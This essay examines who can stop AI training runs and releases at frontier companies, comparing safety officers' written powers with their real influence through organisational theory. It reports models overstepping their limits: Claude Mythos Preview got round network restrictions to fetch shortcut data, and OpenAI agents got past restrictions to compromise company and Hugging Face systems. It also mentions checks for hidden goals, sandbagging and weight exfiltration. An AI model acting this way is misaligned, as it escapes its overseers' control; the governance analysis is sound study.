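# Formal authority and informal influence of safety staff in AI companies

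## Who decides what an AI company builds and releases?

A few frontier companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models near the limit of what the technology can do. Their safety staff work mainly to find, measure or reduce the risks of their employers' models. Some safety staff have formal authority, which is a written right to make, block or reverse a decision. Others rely on informal influence over other people's decisions, which comes from expertise, trust, persuasion and everyone's knowledge that they could resign or speak out. Their authority and influence matter because the companies that profit from releasing a model also make most of the judgments about whether it is safe to release.

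### The people around a model

The chief executive runs the company and usually makes the final decision on what it trains, sells and spends. A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Investors pay for the computers and expect a return, and the sums involved are much of the reason companies hurry. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

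A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Its nearest counterpart is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, but governments have begun to require something similar. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is meant to meet the baseline requirements of newer rules, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

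"Safety staff" covers several different jobs. Alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, and to detect when it does not. Evaluators measure a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI's head of preparedness leads this kind of work. When the company advertised the post in December 2025, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the duties as developing threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to harm), running capability tests, setting risk thresholds and determining when a release needs further safeguards or restrictions.

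Misuse and policy teams deal with what customers do. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against violators and pass what they learn to the safety teams upstream. Security staff protect the company's systems, especially the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that a thief would need to run the model. They used to worry about human intruders, but now they test whether the model itself would try to steal its weights. Governance staff maintain the safety framework, assemble reports for executives and regulators, and follow up suspected breaches. Alignment researchers can contribute most while a model is still in training, whereas misuse teams do much of their work once customers are using it. The same objection can therefore come before a misuse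 team has evidence to support it, but too late for alignment researchers to do much about it.

### Training, and first use inside the company

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example to follow because in April 2026 Anthropic published a long account of how it handled the model. Outsiders see little of the first decision, which is what to train. Executives and research leaders usually make it, since a large training run uses computing power that could serve customers or other research. Safety staff can forecast which dangerous abilities the new model may acquire, screen the data, and vet the simulated tasks it will practise on. Their written grounds for stopping a run are narrow. If a model reaches "Critical", the highest capability level in OpenAI's framework, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One level down, training may continue under stronger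 security.

During training, engineers save successive versions of a model, and staff test them as they appear. Anthropic's researchers had an older model summarise several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour, then checked the summaries for anything alarming. They found that Mythos Preview occasionally got round network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut a task. They found such attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes.

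The next decision was whether Anthropic's own employees could use the model. Previously, they could use a snapshot as soon as tests during training showed it was ready. This time, early signs of very strong general ability worried the company, so it kept the model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours. A team from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen checks in parallel, looking for hidden goals, deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests, and willingness to copy out the weights. The team jointly recommended proceeding, and research leadership reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

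This check could have ended in a "no", but safety staff only advised on the decision, and others made it. In a later review, Anthropic concluded that the 24-hour window had encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures, and that the check had not tested the model hard enough on the long autonomous tasks of most concern. The most worrying behaviour was discovered only afterwards, through monitored use by staff. Anthropic still judged the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

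Internal use of models deserves more attention than it gets, because employees use each model to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often respond to public criticism of released products, while a model used only internally attracts no such criticism, even though choices about it shape what the public later receives. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds limited outside oversight, although rules in California, New York and the EU now call for periodic private reports. For some models, the decision about internal use is the only one, so a safety review that waits for a launch would never reach them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in August 2026 that it had an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans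 to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than those it has already analysed in public.

### Capability tests and safeguards

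A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and the relevant ones here look for abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. The first consists of automated "scalable evaluations", with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. Slower "deep dives" then check those results, for instance by having experts attack the model or by commissioning laboratory studies. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. Evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker may find a way past the model's refusals. They treat the score as a lower bound on what the model could do if more skilled people used it.

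The results go to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews evidence on severe risks and makes recommendations to leadership. Its members judge whether the model has reached "High" capability, which significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, or "Critical" capability, which opens a new route. They may consider the quality of the tests as well as the scores.

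Test scores can leave much to judgment, because a model can saturate a test, meaning it does so well that the test no longer measures how capable it is. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based its finding on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. When assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its judgments increasingly rely on subjective impressions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), writing about a later release, called such assessments "a function of vibes". He thought the results were good most of the time, but he rejected the company's finding that the model fell short of the threshold for automated research. When an assessment depends this much on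 judgment, it matters who drafts it and who signs it, and an evaluator who picks the right test early on may have more influence than someone who objects at the final meeting.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a dangerous ability from turning into harm. Developers train the model to refuse some requests and run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block forbidden ones. They can also monitor accounts, admit only vetted users, and limit what the model can do without a human. At OpenAI, staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, evidence that those safeguards work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protection insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI wants those proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive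 as possible".

Companies often respond to a safety concern by changing a release instead of cancelling it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists options such as gradual release, gated access, and hosting by the developer. In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a less capable model. To launch sooner, Anthropic put robustness and broad coverage ahead of precision and accepted that it would have to refine the filters afterwards. The safety measure made a quick launch possible, which put safety staff and sales staff on the same side, though their interests will not always align.

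### The release decision and what comes after

The last step before release is the "go/no-go" decision. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then determines how a new model changes the existing analysis. The chief executive and the RSO decide together on the periodic reports on overall risk and the development and deployment plans that follow from them, and inform the board and a separate trust. Outside testers, including some from government, contribute findings but do not make the decision.

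Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. In internal testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic states that the decision to withhold it from general sale did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework, the RSP, and its formal assessment was that catastrophic risks remained low. The company held the model back at its own discretion and could have chosen otherwise without breaking its policy. By November it was selling a stronger successor to the public with strong safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply for the less restricted version.

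The company publishes a system card with a major release. This document, often hundreds of pages long, reports the tests, their results and the safeguards. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together. Outsiders get most of what they know about the process from these documents. Because the documents come out after the release decision is made, a reader who finds a flaw can embarrass the company or improve the next assessment, but cannot delay that release.

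After release, misuse teams monitor customers and incident teams investigate what goes wrong. At OpenAI, reports may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and staff then decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which colleagues need to know. Staff also have to monitor the safeguards themselves. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Later evidence can also change a company's official risk assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, and cites recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

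### Decisions that settle the matter early

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want companies to keep a record of the earlier ones that made it inevitable, such as which training environments staff filtered, which evaluations they ran and which incidents they classed as minor. The argument is persuasive because each of these choices limits what anyone can say when the company decides on release. Once a company has paid to train a model, it tends to discuss how to release it rather than whether to. If nobody tested for a particular danger, a person who suspects it has no results to support the concern.

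Whoever allocates computing power also determines how much evidence safety staff will have when they need it, because alignment experiments and large evaluations compete for that power with training runs and paying customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and gives the RSO the task of overseeing whether safety work gets enough resources. It also publishes a roadmap of safety targets, which it describes as goals rather than hard commitments, in the hope that making them public will force departments to make room for them.

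The handling of small warnings may be the least visible of these early decisions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. This delay did not require an executive to overrule a safety officer, because a concern that nobody recognises as serious never reaches anyone with the power to act on it.

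An employee who does see the danger can raise it with the team that runs the tests, the officer or advisory group with a role in the framework, the chief executive, the board, or, at some personal sacrifice, the public. When safety staff object, which of these channels lead to any change?

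## How does authority on paper differ from real influence?

A person can have the right to stop a release but never affect one, while a colleague without that right influences every launch. Economists and sociologists studied this gap long before frontier AI companies existed, and their work yields some predictions about when a company will listen to its safety staff. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced the usual terms: formal authority is the right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. For example, shareholders formally control a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever their divisions propose. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that officials can control much of a bureaucracy without owning any of it. Aghion and Tirole attribute that control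 to information, since subordinates often know more than their superiors.

### A leader who knows less than her staff

The model has a leader, who holds the right to decide, and a staff member, who investigates for her. They face several possible projects that look identical at first. Some would turn out very badly, so neither person wants to choose without knowing more. Each puts effort into learning what the projects are worth. The leader succeeds with probability E and the staff member with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing. The staff member then makes a recommendation, and the leader decides.

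A leader who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best and doesn't need her staff's recommendation. If only her staff have learned them, she does better to accept their proposal than to guess, as long as their interests are close enough to hers that she can expect to gain from it. If nobody has learned them, no project goes ahead. Staff therefore have real authority when they are informed and the leader is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the leader is informed and e is the probability that the staff are.

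As an invented example, suppose that a company's evaluators work out the risks of a new model 80% of the time (e = 0.8). If the chief executive informs herself only 20% of the time (E = 0.2), the evaluators have real authority with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If she informs herself 70% of the time, that probability drops to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, even though the written rules are the same.

The leader's right to overrule matters only when both sides know the facts and want different things. With the same numbers, both sides know the facts 16% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. If they prefer different projects a quarter of the time, she will overrule her staff in 4% of decisions in the first case and 14% in the second. An outsider who sees few overrulings might think the leader respects her staff, when she actually knows too little to disagree with them.

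Aghion and Tirole's model fits some safety decisions better than others. In the model, an uninformed leader has no attractive alternative to her staff's proposal, because choosing blindly risks a disaster. But a chief executive who hears an objection to a launch can go ahead anyway, and she can estimate what the launch would earn without an evaluator's help. She will accept the objection only if she thinks the harm it would prevent outweighs the lost revenue. For safety staff who object to a plan already under way, 0.64 is therefore an upper limit. They come closer to it when the company has to wait for their recommendation, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal coding agents until a team had checked it.

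An uninformed leader still has some power. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can refuse to approve anything until her staff produce evidence that rules out the worst option. This works if the evidence is "hard", meaning she can verify it when she sees it. If the information is "soft", she has only a suggestion. Safety frameworks that require a report before release rely on the same approach, which weakens as capability assessments come to depend on their writers' impressions.

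Approval by itself reveals little about real influence, because an informed leader and an ignorant one may sign the same form. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams that include AI systems rather than safety staff, treats approval as substantive only when the person who gives it can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation. It also notes that whoever controls which evidence and options reach the decision-maker can shape the outcome without any right to approve it.

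Several conditions give staff more real authority without any change in the rules. A leader who supervises many teams has less time to learn about each. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time a leader should spend checking a proposal, and that she should approve it unchecked if she trusts her staff enough. She may also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, because constant interference discourages staff from finding things out.

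The heads of frontier companies are busy and their models age fast. An overloaded leader defers to whoever brings her the proposal, which is often the team that wants to ship rather than the safety staff. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the annual report or the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A safety committee that first hears of a model at the launch review is in much the same position.

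The model also assumes that the leader acquires her knowledge herself, whereas a chief executive learns about an AI model's dangers largely from her own evaluators. In an extension, Aghion and Tirole examine whether staff will tell the leader what they know. Let β be the share of their best outcome that staff still receive when the leader gets her way. Staff whom she can overrule gain from helping her learn only if β is greater than e. At e = 0.8, staff with β = 0.9 will share what they know, while staff with β = 0.5 do better if she stays ignorant and follows their advice. In the basic version of the model, staff who hold the formal right themselves never lose by informing her, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would remain true under every complication.

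A written veto might therefore improve the flow of information even if nobody ever uses it, though the result applies more to some kinds of information than others. An evaluator who fears a catastrophe has good reason to report clear signs of danger, but less reason to volunteer that the test behind them is weak, since an executive could use the admission to dismiss the warning. Staff who are unsure of a fair hearing may also stop mentioning their doubts.

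Leaders who give staff the right to make a decision lose some control, but the staff investigate harder when nobody can overrule them, and the job becomes more attractive. Aghion and Tirole conclude that leaders will delegate decisions that matter little to the leaders themselves, decisions that matter a great deal to the staff, and decisions on which they trust the staff's judgment. They note that company headquarters have traditionally kept control of long-term investment and anything that affects the whole firm's image or strategy. Releasing a flagship model falls into both categories, so it will probably be one of the last decisions that a chief executive hands to a safety officer. Smaller rights, such as the right to demand another test, will probably be easier to get.

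### A veto on loan

Aghion and Tirole accept that a contract, a corporate charter or the law can give staff a right that the leader cannot take back. But Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that inside a firm, the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The boss can still informally delegate the right to decide through a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that lasts only while both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it.

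In a simplified version of the argument, a chief executive promises not to override the safety team's objections. Let T be her one-off gain from overriding them today, such as the revenue from launching on time. Let V be the value to her, in each later period, of keeping the team's trust, so that people report candidly, work hard and stay. If she breaks her promise, she loses V in every later period. Future benefits count for less than present ones, at a discount rate r per period, so the loss is worth V/(1 + r) + V/(1 + r)² + … = V/r today. She keeps her promise only if T is at most V/r.

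With illustrative values of V = 2 and r = 0.1, the limit is 20, so she honours a refusal that would lose her 15 and overrides one that would lose her 30. If r rises to 0.2, the limit falls to 10 and she overrides both.

A lent veto is therefore least reliable when the most money is at stake. A safety team might win a dozen disputes worth 15 each, conclude that it has a veto, and then lose the first dispute worth 30. The earlier wins would have been real, and the chief executive may not have lied, but her promise had a limit that no earlier dispute had reached. Anyone who judges a company by its record needs to know how much money was at stake in those earlier disputes.

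The other two quantities can also change. The discount rate, r, reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end, so it is high for a leader who thinks the next two years will decide the race with her competitors. Competition can thus weaken a safety team's authority even if no policy changes. V is higher when staff could easily find work elsewhere, or when their departure would worry customers and colleagues. It is lower if the leader believes she could replace them, perhaps with AI systems that run the evaluations.

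Putting a right in writing may be worthwhile even if the boss can always take it back, as Aghion and Tirole's account of "contingent delegation" suggests. Under this arrangement, staff act without prior approval. The leader can step in afterwards, but doing so is burdensome, so she does it only when a lot is at stake. Their political example is a president, whom a legislature can remove only through impeachment. A written veto can work in a similar way if overriding it forces the chief executive to amend a public policy, notify the board or explain herself to a regulator.

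Call that cost c, and the limit on T becomes V/r + c. With V = 2, r = 0.1 and c = 12, the limit rises from 20 to 32, so the chief executive now honours the refusal that costs her 30. With r = 0.2, the limit is 22, so she honours the smaller refusal but overrides the larger one. On this view, it is useful to ask what an override of a safety framework would cost and who would find out about it. If the chief executive can waive a rule in private, c is close to zero, however firmly the company worded the rule.

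The simplified version assumes that staff can tell when a leader has broken a promise. A leader who redefines a risk threshold, or asks a friendlier team for a second assessment, may gain most of T while her staff are still arguing over whether she overrode them.

### Structures that exist for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt many departments, policies and professions because society regards them as proper. Having them brings legitimacy and money, whether or not they improve the work. Meyer and Rowan doubted the economists' assumption that a leader sets up a structure because it helps her make decisions. Earlier researchers had found a wide gap between the organisation chart and the work. People often broke rules, failed to carry out decisions, and kept inspections too vague to coordinate anything.

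Workplace safety is one of their examples. Once it has its own laws and professions, a company needs a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces the rules. Another example, uncomfortably close to a modern risk report, is the analyses that companies employ economists to produce. Perhaps nobody reads or believes them, but they still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can point to them as proof that they followed a prudent procedure.

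The proper structures of such an organisation often get in the way of its work, and close inspection would expose the conflict. So the organisation separates its formal structure from its work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It keeps the structure intact, leaves professionals to work unobserved, and sets goals that nobody can fail to meet. Hospitals, in their example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Instead of inspecting, everyone follows a "logic of confidence", assuming that colleagues are doing their jobs and politely overlooking signs that they aren't. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, which is easier than investigating.

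A safety committee becomes a ceremonial channel if it meets but does not change what the company does. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts more ceremony where outsiders find the output hard to evaluate, and a safety team's output is hard to evaluate because it consists of harm that never happens. They also expect organisations in the same industry to resemble each other on paper and differ in practice. If that holds for frontier companies, comparing their published safety frameworks will reveal little about which company would actually stop over a safety concern.

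Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud, because people who commit themselves to an organisation's public image often work hard behind the scenes to live up to it. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall. A company might set up a safety committee to impress regulators but staff it with conscientious people who take the job seriously. The company's public promises would also make it harder to override the committee.

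*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) applies the theory to AI and distinguishes governance formalisation (visible committees, roles and policies) from governance control (the ability to change what an AI system does). Frimpong suggests that regulation can increase the first while weakening the second, because each new layer of oversight spreads authority more widely. The hypothesis is untested and mainly concerns banks, insurers and hospitals that buy AI from someone else. Frimpong's examples of symbolic governance include advisory committees that lack a veto. At frontier companies, however, lacking a veto does not make a committee symbolic, because in Aghion and Tirole's model, advisers who know more than the chief executive can control most decisions without one.

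Decoupling can happen even without a cynical leader. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which looks at product managers who work with generative AI, describes how individual employees also open a gap between policy and practice when they face uncertainty, conflicting incentives or badly defined roles. A manager whose performance targets leave out ethics has little reason to spend time on it. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) applies the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, to a consumer lender, varying the employee's role, the AI system and the type of hard case. It argues that adoption may depend on conditions that a framework cannot create by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the milder claim that leaders' commitment and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice.

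### Telling a working channel from a ceremonial one

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Meyer and Rowan's theory as a reason to distrust a structure that merely exists. They want each frontier company to state publicly who can stop a training run or a release, and they set four requirements for an acceptable answer:

- **An owner.** The company names a person, rather than a committee or a job title, whom others can later ask why the decision went as it did.
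- **A date.** The company states when the arrangement took effect or will take effect.
- **A number.** The answer includes something that an outsider could measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged, how many changed as a result, or how long the checks took.
- **A stop.** Somebody has used the power to stop, or has tested it under independent observation. Otherwise the company admits that neither has happened.

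Each requirement rules out a common evasion. Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations often promise reform when their structure and practice don't match, and a date makes it harder to leave that promise open-ended. The fourth requirement is the most demanding. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that has never been used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", and would rather a company plainly admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its process.

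Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview before internal use does fairly well by this standard. The company gave a date and a duration, and the block did hold the model back. However, the published account attributes the final review to "research leadership" without naming anyone. Because the team recommended proceeding, the account also doesn't show what the leadership would have done if the team had recommended against internal use.

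The four requirements rest on argument and historical analogy, and the paper acknowledges that no theory it cites proves its proposals would work. Three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose. The paper also warns that a named owner with too much personal exposure may choose the decision that is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. At an AI company, an officer might insist on every test in the handbook but never ask whether the handbook covers the new danger.

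The number of releases that safety staff have vetoed can be a badly misleading measure of their influence, though it is the obvious number to ask for. In a hypothetical example, three companies each review ten releases. At the first, product teams know that the safety officer will block a weak plan, so they bring her early drafts and rework seven of them when she objects. At the second, the safety officer has stopped objecting because everyone knows that the chief executive would overrule her. At the third, the safety officer vetoes four releases because product teams ignore safety until the final meeting. The first two companies both record zero vetoes, although the first company's safety officer has the most influence of the three and the second's has none.

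Rosenbacke and colleagues see the same ambiguity in counts of stops, since frequent stops may reflect vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on. Aghion and Tirole found a similar difficulty in measuring real authority. They wrote that one could count how often leaders overrule their staff, but would have to correct for staff who censor themselves because they know their favoured option will fail. Even in spaceflight, where a single "no-go" in the poll before launch holds the rocket, a long run of "go" answers could come from good preparation or from reluctance to speak.

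A better measure is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative number about control. In the example, the count is seven for the first company, zero for the second and four for the third. It also captures outcomes short of a veto, such as an added safeguard. The count means little unless the challenge comes before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on going ahead. If staff log the challenge afterwards, the record is evidence only that somebody listened.

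This measure has faults too. It misses plans that a product team dropped because it could guess the objection. A team could inflate it by putting something outrageous in each draft and then removing it. A simple count also gives ten corrections to a system card more weight than one postponed launch. A partial remedy, drawing on Baker and colleagues' argument, is to record how much time or revenue the company lost by making each change. A change that lost it almost nothing is little evidence of how the company would behave when T is large.

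Aghion and Tirole also suggest less formal ways to identify who has real authority. An investigator could use questionnaires, examine whose interests past decisions served, or find out whose favour people in the organisation seek, since they tend to seek the favour of those with real authority. If product managers show a plan to a particular evaluator weeks before any rule requires it, they presumably think her opinion will matter.

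### Successes that nobody hears about

All of these measures need records from inside the company. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what becomes public, which is a skewed sample. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman's 2001 paper on process improvement in industry, describes the difficulty in its title. MIT Sloan's account of Repenning's more recent work connects it to safety, where managers struggle to win support for invisible successes, especially in high-risk industries where feedback comes late. When an evaluator finds a flaw and an engineer fixes it, customers never see the problem, and after a few months even colleagues may forget it.

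This affects a safety team's authority as well as its reputation. A chief executive can estimate T from a sales forecast, but much of V consists of accidents that did not happen. If she underestimates V, she will override her staff sooner than her own interests justify. So a team that prevents every accident may look like an expense, and it may have to publicize its near misses to keep its influence.

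Safety staff's failures to influence a company leave more public evidence than their successes. People whose warnings had no effect may resign, talk to reporters or testify in court, and after an accident, investigators can publish old emails. People who got what they wanted have little reason to talk and may owe the company confidentiality. The company could describe the successes, but it would often have to admit how close it came to releasing something dangerous.

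Outsiders can greatly underestimate the influence of safety staff if they hear about failed objections more often than successful ones. Suppose safety staff raise 100 objections, of which 60 change the decision and 40 fail. If outsiders hear about one in twenty of the successes and half of the failures, they will know of 3 successes and 20 failures, and will conclude that objections work about 13% of the time instead of 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any frontier company.

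Public accounts can also overstate the influence of safety staff. A company chooses which successes to describe, and it may present a delay it wanted for commercial reasons as a victory for caution. Some failures never surface because staff kept their objections to themselves or nobody recognised the warning, as might have happened at OpenAI without the July audit.

A leaked failure is good evidence that a channel failed once, under particular pressures, but it does not show how often the channel fails. A company's account of a success is more convincing if it includes a dated copy of the plan from before anyone objected. Without that copy, a reader of a system card cannot tell which safeguards the company had already planned and which it added because someone objected.

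## What can safety officers and internal safety groups decide?

Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the final decision on a model's risks. OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group the right to advise the person who decides. In September 2026, OpenAI also said that its head of safety, acting alone, could stop a training run. Other frontier companies publish less about who decides what. Nearly all of these documents are vague about what happens when safety staff and the chief executive disagree.

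### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain the post of RSO and lists six duties, to which it may add others:

1. proposing changes to the policy
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
3. checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
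4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
5. receiving and dealing with reports that somebody may have broken the policy
6. deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

The RSO's power to approve comes closest to a veto. The RSO and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. This most naturally means that both must agree, so the RSO could block a plan by withholding approval. However, the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and does not require a plan to wait in the meantime.

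Anthropic also does not specify who appoints the RSO, how long the officer serves, or who can remove the officer. If the chief executive can remove the RSO, the veto is on loan in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's sense, and will last only as long as the chief executive finds it worth respecting.

The RSO has one power that needs nobody else's agreement, which is to trigger an outside review of certain Risk Reports. These are reports on models that could take over the work of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if the public version of such a report leaves out so much that readers could not judge the overall risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that finding, so the RSO could force a review that the chief executive did not want. The review would expose a weak argument but might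 not delay anything, because the reviewers have 30 days to comment and Anthropic has not promised to wait for them.

Some decisions need approval from more than the two executives. The board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report when Anthropic's case for a model gives a major role to the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks. The rule is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure will find this argument easy to believe. But the RSO's duties include interpreting the policy, which presumably includes judging whether the argument played a "major" role.

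Interpretation of the policy determines how strictly it binds the company. Anthropic (2026) describes several lapses from the first year in its log of policy changes. Staff finished one round of evaluations three days late. They replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with tests they considered better, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it rewrote the policy to extend the deadline and remove the ambiguity. The lapses were small and the company's reasons for the changes were plausible, but larger questions will come up in the same way. The officer who interprets the policy also helps to propose changes to it, which the board must approve.

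An RSO who wants to refuse a model can point to few rules that require a refusal. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It promises the same if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Otherwise the company may pause but does not have to. In most disputes the RSO would therefore have to argue from a personal judgment of the risks and benefits, and the outcome would depend heavily on who the RSO was.

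### A post held by founders

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the current RSO, so the policy alone does not meet the first of Rosenbacke and colleagues' requirements, a named owner.

Kaplan had great influence over Anthropic's research before he had the title, so his influence can't all be credited to it. The title gave him a duty to approve or refuse, and it gave outsiders someone to hold responsible.

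There are good reasons to give the job to someone like him. He can read an evaluation himself and notice when it is weak, and his career does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill. A chief executive who overrode him would also risk a public split between founders, which would be far more damaging than an ordinary manager's resignation. In terms of the earlier example, V is high, so his refusal should hold even when a lot of revenue is at stake.

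The same background creates conflicts of interest. A chief science officer helps produce the models the RSO must judge, and a founder has a financial stake in their success. Two founders who have worked together for years may also share blind spots, in which case a second signature adds little. An executive with two demanding jobs has less time to check what his staff tell him. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, much of the RSO's real authority would then pass to the people who draft the Risk Reports.

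While a founder is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, outsiders cannot tell how much of the officer's authority comes from the post and how much comes from being a founder. Giving the post to an employee with no other senior role would allow a clearer test. If that person refused to approve a valuable launch and the launch waited, the delay would be due to the powers written into the post.

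### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, which it can renew. It also appoints the chair, who settles anything the group cannot. "Leadership" here means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. One person can therefore choose the advisers, receive their advice and make the decision.

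The SAG can find the safeguards for a proposed release sufficient or insufficient, or ask for more evidence. It considers the model, its safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create.

None of these findings binds the chief executive, who makes all final decisions and can accept any risk that remains after the safeguards. The chief executive can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

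This clause removes a common source of informal power, the ability to delay a launch while the company waits for an answer. The SAG can ask for another test, but the chief executive does not have to wait for the result. The clause is reasonable for urgent decisions, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, which a divided committee should not be able to prevent. But OpenAI did not limit it to emergencies, and the framework already has a fast-track procedure for those.

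The SAG itself decides some earlier questions. It approves the threat models on which OpenAI bases its tests. It can demand a deep dive when automated results leave doubts, and it can ask independent experts for their opinion. It also makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a borderline model. That may be its most useful power, because a product team could otherwise avoid the whole review by persuading everyone that its new agent was a minor update.

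The framework also makes it harder to override the group in secret. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, the company publishes its reasons for going ahead, but it does not promise to tell the public when those reasons differ from the SAG's advice.

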